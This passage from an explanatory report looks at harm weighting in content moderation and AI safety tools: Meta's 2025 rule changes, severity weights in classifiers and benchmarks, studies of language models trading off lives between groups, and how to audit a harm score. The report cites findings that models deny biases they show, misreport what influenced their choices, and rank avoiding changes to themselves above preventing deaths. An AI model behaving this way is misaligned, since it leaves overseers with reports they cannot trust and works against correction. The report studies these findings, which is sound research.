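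Meta also rewrote its rules, and some of the new priorities are explicit. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), users may now allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Meta also moved allegations of less serious crime from Tier 1 to Tier 2, which does not protect migrants, so users may now claim that most migrants are thieves, as the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) explains. The digital rights group EFF supported reducing mistakes but criticised Meta for relaxing its standards selectively, particularly towards LGBTQ people.

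### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published 17 recommendations in April 2025. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board asked Meta to assess how the new rules affected LGBTQ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to examine whether reducing automatic detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries at war or in crisis.

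Meta's rules against calling migrants sexual predators apply only when a post refers to more than half of migrants, and moderators leave a post up if that is unclear. A majority of the Board also wanted to reverse this presumption and remove "immigrants are gang rapists" unless the user made clear that only some were meant. A minority thought this would burden people discussing a legitimate election issue.

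When Meta waits for reports, a post can go without human review even after people report it. In November 2025 a user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported it and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) ruled that the video was hate speech against refugees, though a minority read it as an attack on the politician's supposed views. Automatic detection had also failed before the change, when Meta's systems missed a blatantly dehumanizing comment about people with Down syndrome that became one of the Board's April 2025 cases.

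### Effects by group

Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether there was less hate speech on the platform or less enforcement.

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a study of Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, in the six months before and after the change. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the shares follow from them:

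| Comments | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |

The number of hateful comments more than quadrupled, but their share of all comments rose by about 70 per cent, and the share that was bullying did not change. Meta had started recommending more political content at about the same time, which probably explains much of the extra volume. Language models classified the comments with about 79 per cent accuracy, which is low for finding something that makes up less than 1 per cent of the total.

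Automatic removals across Meta's platforms roughly halved, from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, too little to make up the difference. Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. But prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so newly permitted posts no longer add to it.

There is little evidence about particular groups. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) found that antisemitic comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30. But all comments to them rose eightfold, and ADL described the antisemitic proportion as relatively consistent, so the figures do not show that antisemitic comments grew faster than others. Advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 users from groups that Meta's rules protect, and most said they felt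 less safe, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened 'Hateful Conduct' Policy*. The survey is evidence of how the policy change felt to these users, but it does not establish how much abuse they received.

Meta could answer the question from its own records. Its December 2025 human rights report (Meta, 2025) covers 2024 and omits the January 2025 changes. Its enforcement reports give prevalence by type of violation, not by target. Facebook had earlier told Laura Murphy, who led its civil rights audit, that it did not record which groups hate speech attacked. But its researchers had already counted hate speech deletions and reports by target group, and the auditors never saw the results.

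## Severity ratings in AI safety classifiers and benchmarks

AI safety researchers usually publish their severity scores, whereas the public learned about Facebook's from internal documents that reached a newspaper. The researchers' scores appear in safety classifiers (programs that judge whether a chatbot should answer a request) and in benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

Most AI safety benchmarks do not grade the severity of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such a test gives every failure the same weight, so a set of bomb-making instructions counts the same as a rude joke. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification, such as earlier research or an industry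 standard. The other 22 used their creators' judgment, took labels from a language model or gave no reason.

### From a list of harms to a score

SafetyAnalyst is a classifier that shows its working. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, describe how it handles a request such as "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" A language model assumes that a chatbot answers helpfully and lists everyone the answer might affect. For each of these stakeholders, it lists actions that could harm them and the effects of each action. It then rates how likely each effect is (low, medium or high), how bad it would be (minor, significant, substantial or major) and whether it would happen immediately or later. A second model does the same for benefits. A formula adds everything up:

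Harmfulness = Σ (over stakeholders, actions and effects) of W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Each W is a weight between 0 and 1. Benefits count as negative numbers, and the classifier treats a request as unsafe if the total is above zero. These are the largest entries for the phishing question:

| Effect | Who is affected | Likelihood | Extent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
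| Social harm, such as a damaged reputation | People at risk of phishing | High | Significant | +0.21 |
| Financial loss | People at risk of phishing | Medium | Substantial | +0.07 |
| Financial loss | Businesses | Medium | Significant | +0.07 |
| Accurate information (two entries) | Businesses and organisations | High | Significant | −0.26 |
| Accurate information | Users of AI models | High | Significant | −0.13 |

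The total, including the smaller entries, is −0.05, so the classifier narrowly allows the question. Anyone who disagrees can see that losing money to a scam counts a third as much as the social harm of falling for one, because the model rated the social harm as more likely.

### How safe-or-unsafe labels became weights

Li and colleagues used a computer to fit the formula's 28 weights instead of choosing each one themselves. They took 500 requests from WildJailbreak, a largely synthetic dataset, and adjusted the weights until the scores matched the requests' labels as closely as possible. Half of the requests were labelled harmful and half benign. The researchers say the results measure the values of whoever supplied the labels, whether people or language models.

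Defamation had the highest weight of the 16 types of harmful action, followed by child harm and self-harm, though nobody had asked the labellers whether defamation was worse than harming a child. If the labellers had marked requests that mock disabled people as benign, the fitting would probably have lowered the weight for hate speech or discrimination, and later requests of that type would have scored as less harmful.

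The fitting also determined how much each level of severity counts. Minor harms count for almost nothing, and the other three levels count equally. By the researchers' definitions, a "significant" harm can be reversed with effort, while a "major" one is irreversible and may destroy a person's quality of life, yet the fitted score treats them as equally bad. Randomly shuffling the severity ratings lowered accuracy on one standard test only from 90.9 to 90.7 out of 100, while shuffling the likelihood ratings lowered it to 82.0. Severity probably had so little effect because the labels record only whether a request is unsafe, not how unsafe it is.

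The model rates any chance of harm below 30 per cent as low, and the fitted weight for low likelihood is close to zero. A 25 per cent chance of death therefore adds almost nothing to the score, whereas an ordinary calculation of expected harm would count it as a quarter of a death.

None of the 28 weights depends on who is harmed, but groups can still count unequally. The formula adds up entries in a list, so "people at risk of phishing" and "businesses" each count as one stakeholder, however many people they contain. The total therefore depends on which groups the model lists separately and which it leaves out. When tested on a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months old, SafetyAnalyst failed to list the physical harm to the babies.

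The severity levels also mix how badly a harm affects someone with how far it spreads, since they describe minor harms as "isolated" and major ones as "systemic". An irreversible injury to a few people with a rare disability fits neither description, and a rater could reasonably give it a low rating because so few people have the condition.

Li and colleagues recruited 126 people to check the models' lists. For the two small models that SafetyAnalyst uses, participants judged 70 per cent of the severity ratings for harms reasonable but only 54 per cent of the harmful effects plausible. The researchers call this broad agreement, which overstates the second result.

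### Changing the weights

An operator can change SafetyAnalyst's weights by hand or refit them to labels from a different community. The phishing example implies a weight of about 0.21 for deception. Raising that weight by a quarter would add about 0.09 to the three harms in the table, which would push the total above zero and block the question. It would also raise the score of every other request involving deception.

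Some changes would require new weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a business might want to increase the weight for financial loss, but the fitted weights apply to types of action, not types of effect. A death and a lost patent therefore count equally if they result from the same type of action and have the same ratings. An operator who wanted to prioritize children or disabled people would likewise have to add a weight for stakeholders. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same controls to build in a prejudice.

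Most competing classifiers have no such controls, because they learn to label requests directly and their reasons are hard to extract. SafetyAnalyst is more open and still performed better, averaging 81.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for the best rival built for the task. It was slower, however, taking about 6 seconds per request, compared with 0.2 for the rival.

### AI Harmonics and the ranking of groups

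SafetyAnalyst has no weight for who is harmed, whereas AI Harmonics depends on one. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a method for deciding which types of AI harm regulators should tackle first. They start with 816 expert annotations of real incidents, which record the type of harm and the group affected. They then rank nine groups by how serious a harm is when it falls on them:

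| Severity | Group |
|---|---|
| 9 (most severe) | General public |
| 8 | Government and public sector |
| 7 | Vulnerable groups, including women, children, disabled people, and ethnic and religious minorities |
| 6 | Users |
| 5 | Workers |
| 4 | Investors |
| 3 | Businesses |
| 2 | Subjects, such as patients, students and immigrants whom a system targets and who have little control over it |
| 1 | Artists and content creators |

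Harm to disabled people therefore ranks below harm to a government department, and harm to a patient or an immigrant ranks below harm to an investor. Vei and colleagues give no substantive reason for this order. They say it is "for illustrative purposes only" and that users can replace it with their own. But in their abstract they conclude from it that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

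They present their score as a measure of how concentrated harm is among the most severely affected groups. The formula reduces to an average rank:

Score = (average severity rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

A type of harm that fell only on vulnerable groups (women, children, disabled people and minorities) would score (7 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.72. A harm that fell only on government would score 0.83, and one that fell only on the general public 0.94. Political and economic harm scored highest in the study, at 0.85, so no harm confined to vulnerable groups could have outranked it, however badly it hurt them.

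The researchers tested whether the order mattered by swapping randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring ranks. After one, two or five swaps, the ranking of harm types hardly changed, with correlations between 0.97 and 1. But the disputed change, which moves vulnerable groups to the top, is not random. It takes two particular swaps, first with government and then with the public. Two random swaps among the eight neighbouring pairs would produce it about once in 64 attempts.

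A second test considers every possible order of the nine groups. The score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so its score under the illustrative order is close to the maximum. Physical harm has the same range but scored only 0.73 under that order. In the data, physical harm most often affected vulnerable groups, then users. Ranking those two groups highest could raise its score to 0.86 and would probably make it the first priority.

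### UtilityBench and the ordinary adult

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates how much harm a wrong answer would do for each of 15,000 questions from fields including medicine, law and programming. Half of the questions have a correct answer, and a model should decline to answer the rest, for example because they lack necessary information. Judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a harm score for each question.

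The judges were language models. The penalties based on their judgments range from 0.07 to 104.7, so the worst error counts as much as about 1,480 of the mildest. The researchers set the median penalty at 2, twice the value of a correct answer, because psychologists have found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

The costs determine when a model should attempt an answer. Let p be the chance that its answer is right and L the cost of an error. Declining a question that has an answer costs 2. The model should answer when:

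p ≥ (L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

A guess is worth making at any level of confidence when the penalty is 2, the median. The model's confidence should be at least 51 per cent at the average penalty of 5.1, and 97 per cent at the highest penalty.

All the judges had to imagine "an ordinary adult" relying on the wrong answer. Suppose a mistake about a drug dose would do 5 units of harm to an ordinary adult but 50 to someone with kidney disease. The model should be 50 per cent confident before answering the first person and 94 per cent confident before answering the second. If the benchmark sets the harm at 5 for everyone, it rewards a model for answering both when it is 70 per cent confident. The assumption mentions no protected trait, but it understates the harm wherever children, pregnant women, or old or disabled people would suffer more from the same error.

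As a check on the models' ranking, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean they were identical, which suggests that they share about half their variation. Lei and colleagues also found agreement among questions from the same source, so it did not come only from broad differences between subjects, such as medicine mattering more than trivia. But the students worked under the same assumption about an ordinary adult, so their agreement cannot show whether that assumption is a good one.

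The error penalties also affect which models rank highest. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions that had answers, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62 per cent. Gemini still scored higher overall, 0.82 against 0.73, because it made fewer of the heavily penalised errors and more often declined when it should have.

Yu and colleagues built an example benchmark about American teenagers' mental health using four severity levels from an established clinical assessment. They asked experts to assign a value to each level, and the resulting values were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest, whereas with evenly spaced values it would count as much as three. Readers can check the levels against the clinical assessment, but how much each level counts relative to the others still depends on the experts' judgment.

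### Who does the rating

A severity rating may depend on who gives it, as it did for wheelchairs in Oregon's telephone survey. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed the *PLURIHARMS* dataset, which has the same lead author as SafetyAnalyst, to measure such differences for AI. They asked 100 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 requests, which produced 15,000 ratings. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

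People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. People's race, income, sexual orientation and how important religion was to them did not predict ratings on their own, but some changed how people reacted to particular subjects. For example, race and sexual orientation were associated with how much a risk to children raised the rating.

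The raters' traits had small effects, explaining 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3 per cent. Raters gave higher ratings to requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and relatively low ones to requests involving psychological or social harm. A score fitted to these ratings would therefore tend to give less weight to humiliation and exclusion, which make up much of the harm hate speech does.

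A person's own past ratings were a much better guide than their demographic group. Li and colleagues gave AI systems 100 rated requests and had them predict each person's ratings of the other 50. The table gives the average error in points on the 100-point scale:

| Method | Learning from everyone's average ratings | Learning from the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown the rated examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
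| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, with refitted weights | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Personal examples reduced GPT-4.1's error by 23 per cent, but it was still off by almost 20 points on average. With no examples, its error was 26.3, so learning the average opinion hardly helped. SafetyAnalyst did worse than that even after the researchers refitted its weights to each person, which suggests its 28 weights leave out much of what people consider when they judge harm.

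The sample was small and entirely American, so the study cannot show how much ratings differ between countries. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Ali and colleagues that also found differences between groups. Men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal participants did, and Black participants saw more than White participants did.

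### What a majority vote discards

A filter has to allow a request or block it, so someone has to turn many ratings into one decision. A common method is a majority vote. In this invented example, 100 people rate two posts, and ten of the raters belong to a minority that post A insults:

| Raters who call the post harmful | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Everyone else | 27 of 90 | 32 of 90 |
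| Total | 36 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Majority label | Safe | Safe |

The two posts get the same label, although nearly everyone insulted by post A finds it harmful. The vote also discards how close the result was and how strongly people felt. Averaging 0-to-100 ratings would preserve some information about how strongly people felt, but not about who objected. A model trained on the majority labels would learn that posts like A are harmless, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people would only reinforce that pattern.

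Li and colleagues argue that developers should treat such disagreement as information about people's values and not average it away as noise. The strongest practical objection is that some of it is noise, because raters misread requests and get tired. Separating that noise from real differences in values is also expensive. PluriHarms needed 100 ratings per request, while SafetyAnalyst's weights came from a single label per request.

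Personalised filters avoid the need for one decision that applies to every user, but they suit only harms that fall on the user. A filter can learn to block violent stories for a user who finds them upsetting and allow them for others. But a user's tolerance for harassment is no reason to help him harass a neighbour, since the neighbour would suffer the harm. Most of the harms in this report fall on someone other than the person making the choice.

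For those cases, a developer can keep the separate ratings and still reach one decision by a stated rule. For example, a rule that blocks any post that most members of a listed group call harmful would block post A and allow post B. But with only ten minority raters, one person's change of mind can reverse a close result. Each group added to the list can also block a post on its own, so the filter blocks more, including things that members of other minorities want to say.

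The developer would also have to record raters' race, sex or disability. Li and colleagues warn that findings about such traits could be used to stereotype people, and in their own results the traits predicted so little that a group's average would be wrong for many of its members.

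## How language models trade off lives between groups

When a developer lets a language model rate harms, as in UtilityBench, the ratings depend on harm weights that nobody wrote down. One way to discover these weights is to make the model choose between outcomes, such as saving one person in Japan or several in the United States, and work out which weights would produce its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and reported that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Other researchers have since disputed what that figure measures.

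### From choices to an exchange rate

The researchers gave the model two options, each describing something that had happened, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each question ten times in most experiments, and always presented the options in both orders. To avoid testing every pair, they used a program to pick the pairs whose ranking was still hardest to predict.

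The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model picks more often. Because a model's answers vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(model picks *x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two means are equal and about 0.84 when the number is 1. Across 500 varied outcomes, the formula fitted the answers of more capable models better. The largest models made circular choices (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) less than 1 per cent of the time.

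To get exchange rates, the researchers varied the number of people saved. The utilities for each group mostly lay close to a logarithmic curve, and the researchers dropped any group whose utilities did not:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are fitted separately for each group. Suppose that a is 0.8 for both countries, while b is 3.0 for Japan and 1.16 for the United States (these values are invented). Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 0.8 × ln(1) + 3.0 = 3.0. The number of Americans with the same utility follows from:

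0.8 × ln(N) + 1.16 = 3.0

ln(N) = 1.84 ÷ 0.8 = 2.3

N ≈ 10

The exchange rate is very sensitive to a, which measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of people. If a were 0.4, the same gap between the countries would imply about 100 American lives for one Japanese life. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a modest difference between groups.

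If a differs between countries, the exchange rate between their lives depends on how many lives are compared. If a is 1 for the United States and 0.8 for Japan, and one Japanese life equals 6.3 American lives, then 100 Japanese lives equal about 250 American lives, or 2.5 each. The curve also gives the step from 1 life to 10 the same value as the step from 100 to 1,000. A planner could not use such a rate directly in a sum of expected harm, which counts every life saved equally however many others are saved.

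### Country, religion, race and sex

In its choices, GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives well above American ones. Its choices also implied that one atheist life counted as much as about ten Christian lives. When Mazeika and colleagues compared well-being, measured in quality-adjusted life years, GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above a middle-class American's. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

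*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an October 2025 post by the blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status. According to the post, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria at about 20 times the American rate, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China and Japan, then Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Giving priority to people in poorer countries could explain much of that order, but not a tenfold gap between Japan and the United States, which are both rich.

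These are the approximate rates for race:

| Model | White lives equal to one Black life | White lives equal to one South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 1 | About 1 |

GPT-5 treated the other races almost equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed much the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the developer's country. The gaps between the sexes were smaller. A man was worth about two thirds as much as a woman in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, and a woman was worth 4.35 men in GPT-5 Mini's. Arctotherium doubts that most of the companies intended these results and suspects that only Grok's near-equality was deliberate.

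Two reports from October 2026 suggest that language models favor some groups' lives over others, though neither is strong evidence. Life.ru's *Её жизнь дороже?* (2026), a Russian news story, describes a study by Bolzoni and Capraro of ten models from nine developers. GPT agreed to sacrifice a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but refused to sacrifice a woman. *The Lifeboat Test* (2026), published by the automated outlet The Stochastic Parrot, had 22 models choose which lifeboats to save. When the rules forbade leaving the choice to chance, the models saved boats labelled White least often.

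### Values or news?

Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about states of the world without telling it that it was deciding whom to save. News that ten people in Norway recovered from cholera also suggests that the disease has reached a country where it is very rare. A model could therefore prefer the same news from a poorer country where cholera is more common, without valuing Norwegian lives less.

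Mazeika replied to critics that the questions were about terminal illness, which kills people everywhere, so a model can infer little else about a country from a cure. Adding the words "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the results. This answers the cholera example well. But when one critic reworded the questions to say explicitly that only one of the two outcomes could happen, the gaps between countries shrank dramatically. Mazeika also said that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

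The news explanation fits the results for race and sex less well, because learning that a white person or a man had a terminal illness is not surprising. Those results have a different weakness, because models react to the labels used for groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from bottom. Both phrases refer to the same people, so the difference in rank cannot measure how much the model values their lives. It more likely reflects the tone of the texts in which each phrase usually appears. The words "white" and "Black" may carry similar associations, and the method cannot separate a model's response to the word from its response to the group.

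### Option order and the missing neutral answer

When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter even when the options are swapped. GPT-4o tended to pick A in these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B. Critics took this as a sign that the answers were partly arbitrary.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model may always pick the same letter because it is indifferent between the options and the format allows no other way to show this. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it picked option A whichever was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they cut it to $1,000. Averaging the answers from the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted choices left out of the fitting much better.

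This defence of the averaging is convincing. A model that always picks A gives each country the same number of votes, so a bias towards A could not have produced the ranking. The defence also implies that models are often indifferent between the options, and that a forced choice hides this when the question is asked in only one order. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of gender bias, found that several models changed their top answer in 22 to 63 per cent of cases when only the order of the options changed.

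In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare every possible pair of the 11 countries from the original study on two rating scales. Every point on the four-point scale favoured one country or the other, and GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. The five-point scale added a midpoint, "No preference". GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

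Tie-breaking can't fully explain GPT-4o's forced choices between lives. If GPT-4o valued lives equally and favored one group only to break ties, it would switch as soon as the other option saved one more person, and its exchange rates would be barely above 1. The original study found rates of about ten. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their result leaves open whether GPT-4o would still pick one Japanese life over nine American lives if it could decline to choose.

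GPT-4o's answer of "No preference" when asked outright and its answer to a forced choice are both outputs of the same model, and neither has a special claim to be the real one. The forced choice therefore doesn't show that "No preference" is just a polite denial. Which answer matters to an organization that uses a model depends on which kind of question its own system gives the model.

### The same choice in a different task

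The original researchers found that GPT-4o's rankings held up when they translated the questions, added typos, renamed the options or put pages of unrelated code before the questions. These checks changed how the question looked but not what the model had to do. In practice, models usually make such choices while doing some other task.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven world regions, and could reason briefly before each choice. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed position significantly between at least two tasks. Human life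 was among the less stable subjects, while disasters such as nuclear war stayed near the bottom throughout.

To see how far the trade-offs moved, the researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's in each task, then compared the largest result with the smallest:

| Model | Shift for the median pair of outcomes | One pair in ten shifted by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69-fold | 20.75-fold |
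| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15-fold | 5.40-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33-fold | 21.64-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49-fold | 36.73-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68-fold | 25.41-fold |

The five medians average 2.47. These are ratios of utilities, not of numbers of lives, although Trhlik and colleagues call them exchange rates. In the invented example above, the two countries' utilities were 3.0 and 1.16, a ratio of 2.6, while the exchange rate was ten lives to one. A 2.47-fold shift therefore does not mean that a rate of ten becomes 25. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains some of the values in the right-hand column. When the researchers compared human lives only with gaining $1 million or $100 million, the typical shift was 1.89-fold.

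Even the smaller figure is a problem for anyone who wants to quote a model's value for a life. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to the AI itself above preventing one death when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other tasks. Asking the question without a task, as earlier studies did, doesn't provide a neutral baseline either. The resulting rankings differed from those in the other settings more than the rankings from any setting except Reddit did.

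### Do the preferences affect what models do?

If a model's preference for saving people of one nationality affected more than its forced choices, it might produce better work for a reward that saved them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the forced choices and found consistent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving people from a favoured country, and others low. Other language models judged the work and were not told which reward was on offer.

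| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to try hard against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful reward against no stated reward | 40.5% |

The reward made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although the other changes affected it in ways the judges could detect. Even when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not motivate models the way desires motivate people, so a troubling exchange rate is not in itself a safety concern. Because of the cost, they did not test the most advanced models.

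That conclusion is well supported for effort, but it should not much reassure someone who wants a model to judge harm. A model can apply its rankings as a judge without being motivated by them, because judging means saying which of two outcomes is worse. This is almost exactly the task in the forced-choice questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction. It found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but it found mixed or no evidence that preferences affected how well they did a task.

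### Models as judges of harm

Experiments with more detailed decisions still find differences between groups, but much smaller ones than a rate of 20 to 1 would suggest. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) had models choose between doctors with different ratings, prices and names. Compared with a white man, a Hispanic woman was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be recommended, a South Asian woman 5.1 points and a Black woman 3.9 points. Gender and ethnicity together accounted for 6.5 per cent of the influence on the models' choices, less than the 8.2 per cent from a doctor's position in the list. The models could also consider patients' ratings and prices, whereas a question about saving N people from group X gives them only a number and a group label.

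Effects can be larger when the options differ in little besides the group affected. In one scenario in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off favoured an area of public housing over a wealthier area in 86 per cent of runs. Many people would defend giving priority to the worse off, but an agency that used the model would have adopted that priority without deciding to.

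A model's explanations are a poor guide to such priorities. In the study of doctors, models cited gender and ethnicity as reasons in at most 0.03 per cent of cases each. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) swapped the genders of the people in a dilemma and asked seven models whether gender had influenced them. All seven changed some decisions after a swap, but they often reported that gender had no influence. A supervisor who reads the stated reasons would therefore miss most of the effect.

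A tie-break can do damage when many cases are close. Suppose a complaints queue contains 200 pairs of equally serious cases, each with one complaint from group A and one from group B. A model that breaks every tie against group A puts it second 200 times, while a coin toss would do so about 100 times. If the model did this because of the complainants' race, it would be direct discrimination, even if it answered "No preference" whenever that option was offered. Khan and colleagues' result suggests letting the judge declare a tie and then settling ties by lottery or by a published rule.

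Models may not use that option as often as people would. Penn State researchers compared how language models and people decide which patient should get a kidney. According to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, the models prioritized very different characteristics than people did and showed little of the indecision that people express over hard cases. Rating each case separately may also help. When Khan and colleagues had models assess job applicants' cover letters, separate ratings stayed closer to neutral than direct comparisons, the method UtilityBench used.

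The findings about context mean that a developer has to test the judge in the task it will perform, with the same instructions and the same way of recording answers. *When the Top Answer Decides* reports that one gender gap for the model Qwen3.8-27B was 1.50 when answers were read from option letters and 0.59 when they were read from generated text. A test of a chatbot's opinions about hypothetical lives is weak evidence of how the same model will rank complaints, and a new version of the model may rank them differently.

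Developers can also try to change the weights directly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen. A larger Llama model played six citizens for each question, using profiles drawn from US census data and an assigned political party. The retrained model therefore learned to match another language model's predictions of what Americans would choose.

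## How to audit a harm objective for hidden group priorities

Most of the priorities described so far came to light because an outsider could see a formula or its data. An organization can also look for them itself, before it starts using a score, by running a series of checks. An invented hospital shows how they work. It can offer an early operation to two of four patients, and it ranks them by how much harm waiting would do:

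Score = (points per year of life × years of life lost) + (points per year of pain × years of severe pain)

The managers are considering two sets of harm weights. The survival weights give 10 points for a year of life and 2 for a year of severe pain, and the relief weights give 10 and 6. The formula does not include sex, but it estimates pain from past painkiller prescriptions. The hospital has not noticed that its doctors prescribe women half as much painkiller as men for the same pain. The last column below shows what a specialist would find.

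| Patient | Years of life lost by waiting | Years of pain, from prescriptions | Years of pain, from full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Listing the choices

The audit starts with a written list of the choices behind the score. The hospital's list would include the two weights, the use of prescriptions to measure pain, the time horizon, and the decision to leave out lost earnings and the strain on relatives. Auditors compile the list from documents and interviews. This can reveal choices that nobody remembers making, but it doesn't show which choices matter.

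Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how to find out which design choices most affect the gap between groups. They built models to predict which Americans have public health insurance, listed nine design choices and ran all 61,440 combinations. The gap between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, the full scale, and had little to do with accuracy. The most influential choice was how to divide the data between training and testing, which explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in the gap. An auditor who listed only the choices that sound moral would have missed it. Running every combination takes a lot of computation, but a random 1 per cent of them was enough to identify the most important choices.

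The auditor should also ask which target variables the team abandoned, and why. *Measurement as Bricolage* draws on interviews with 15 data scientists, who sometimes swapped one target variable for another because the first was hard to predict. A team may have dropped a better measure of need for this reason, and the final documentation may not mention the swap.

The list should also cover the steps before and after the score, such as who gets referred and how staff break ties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that components that are fair on their own can be unfair when combined.

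### Comparing people with equal need

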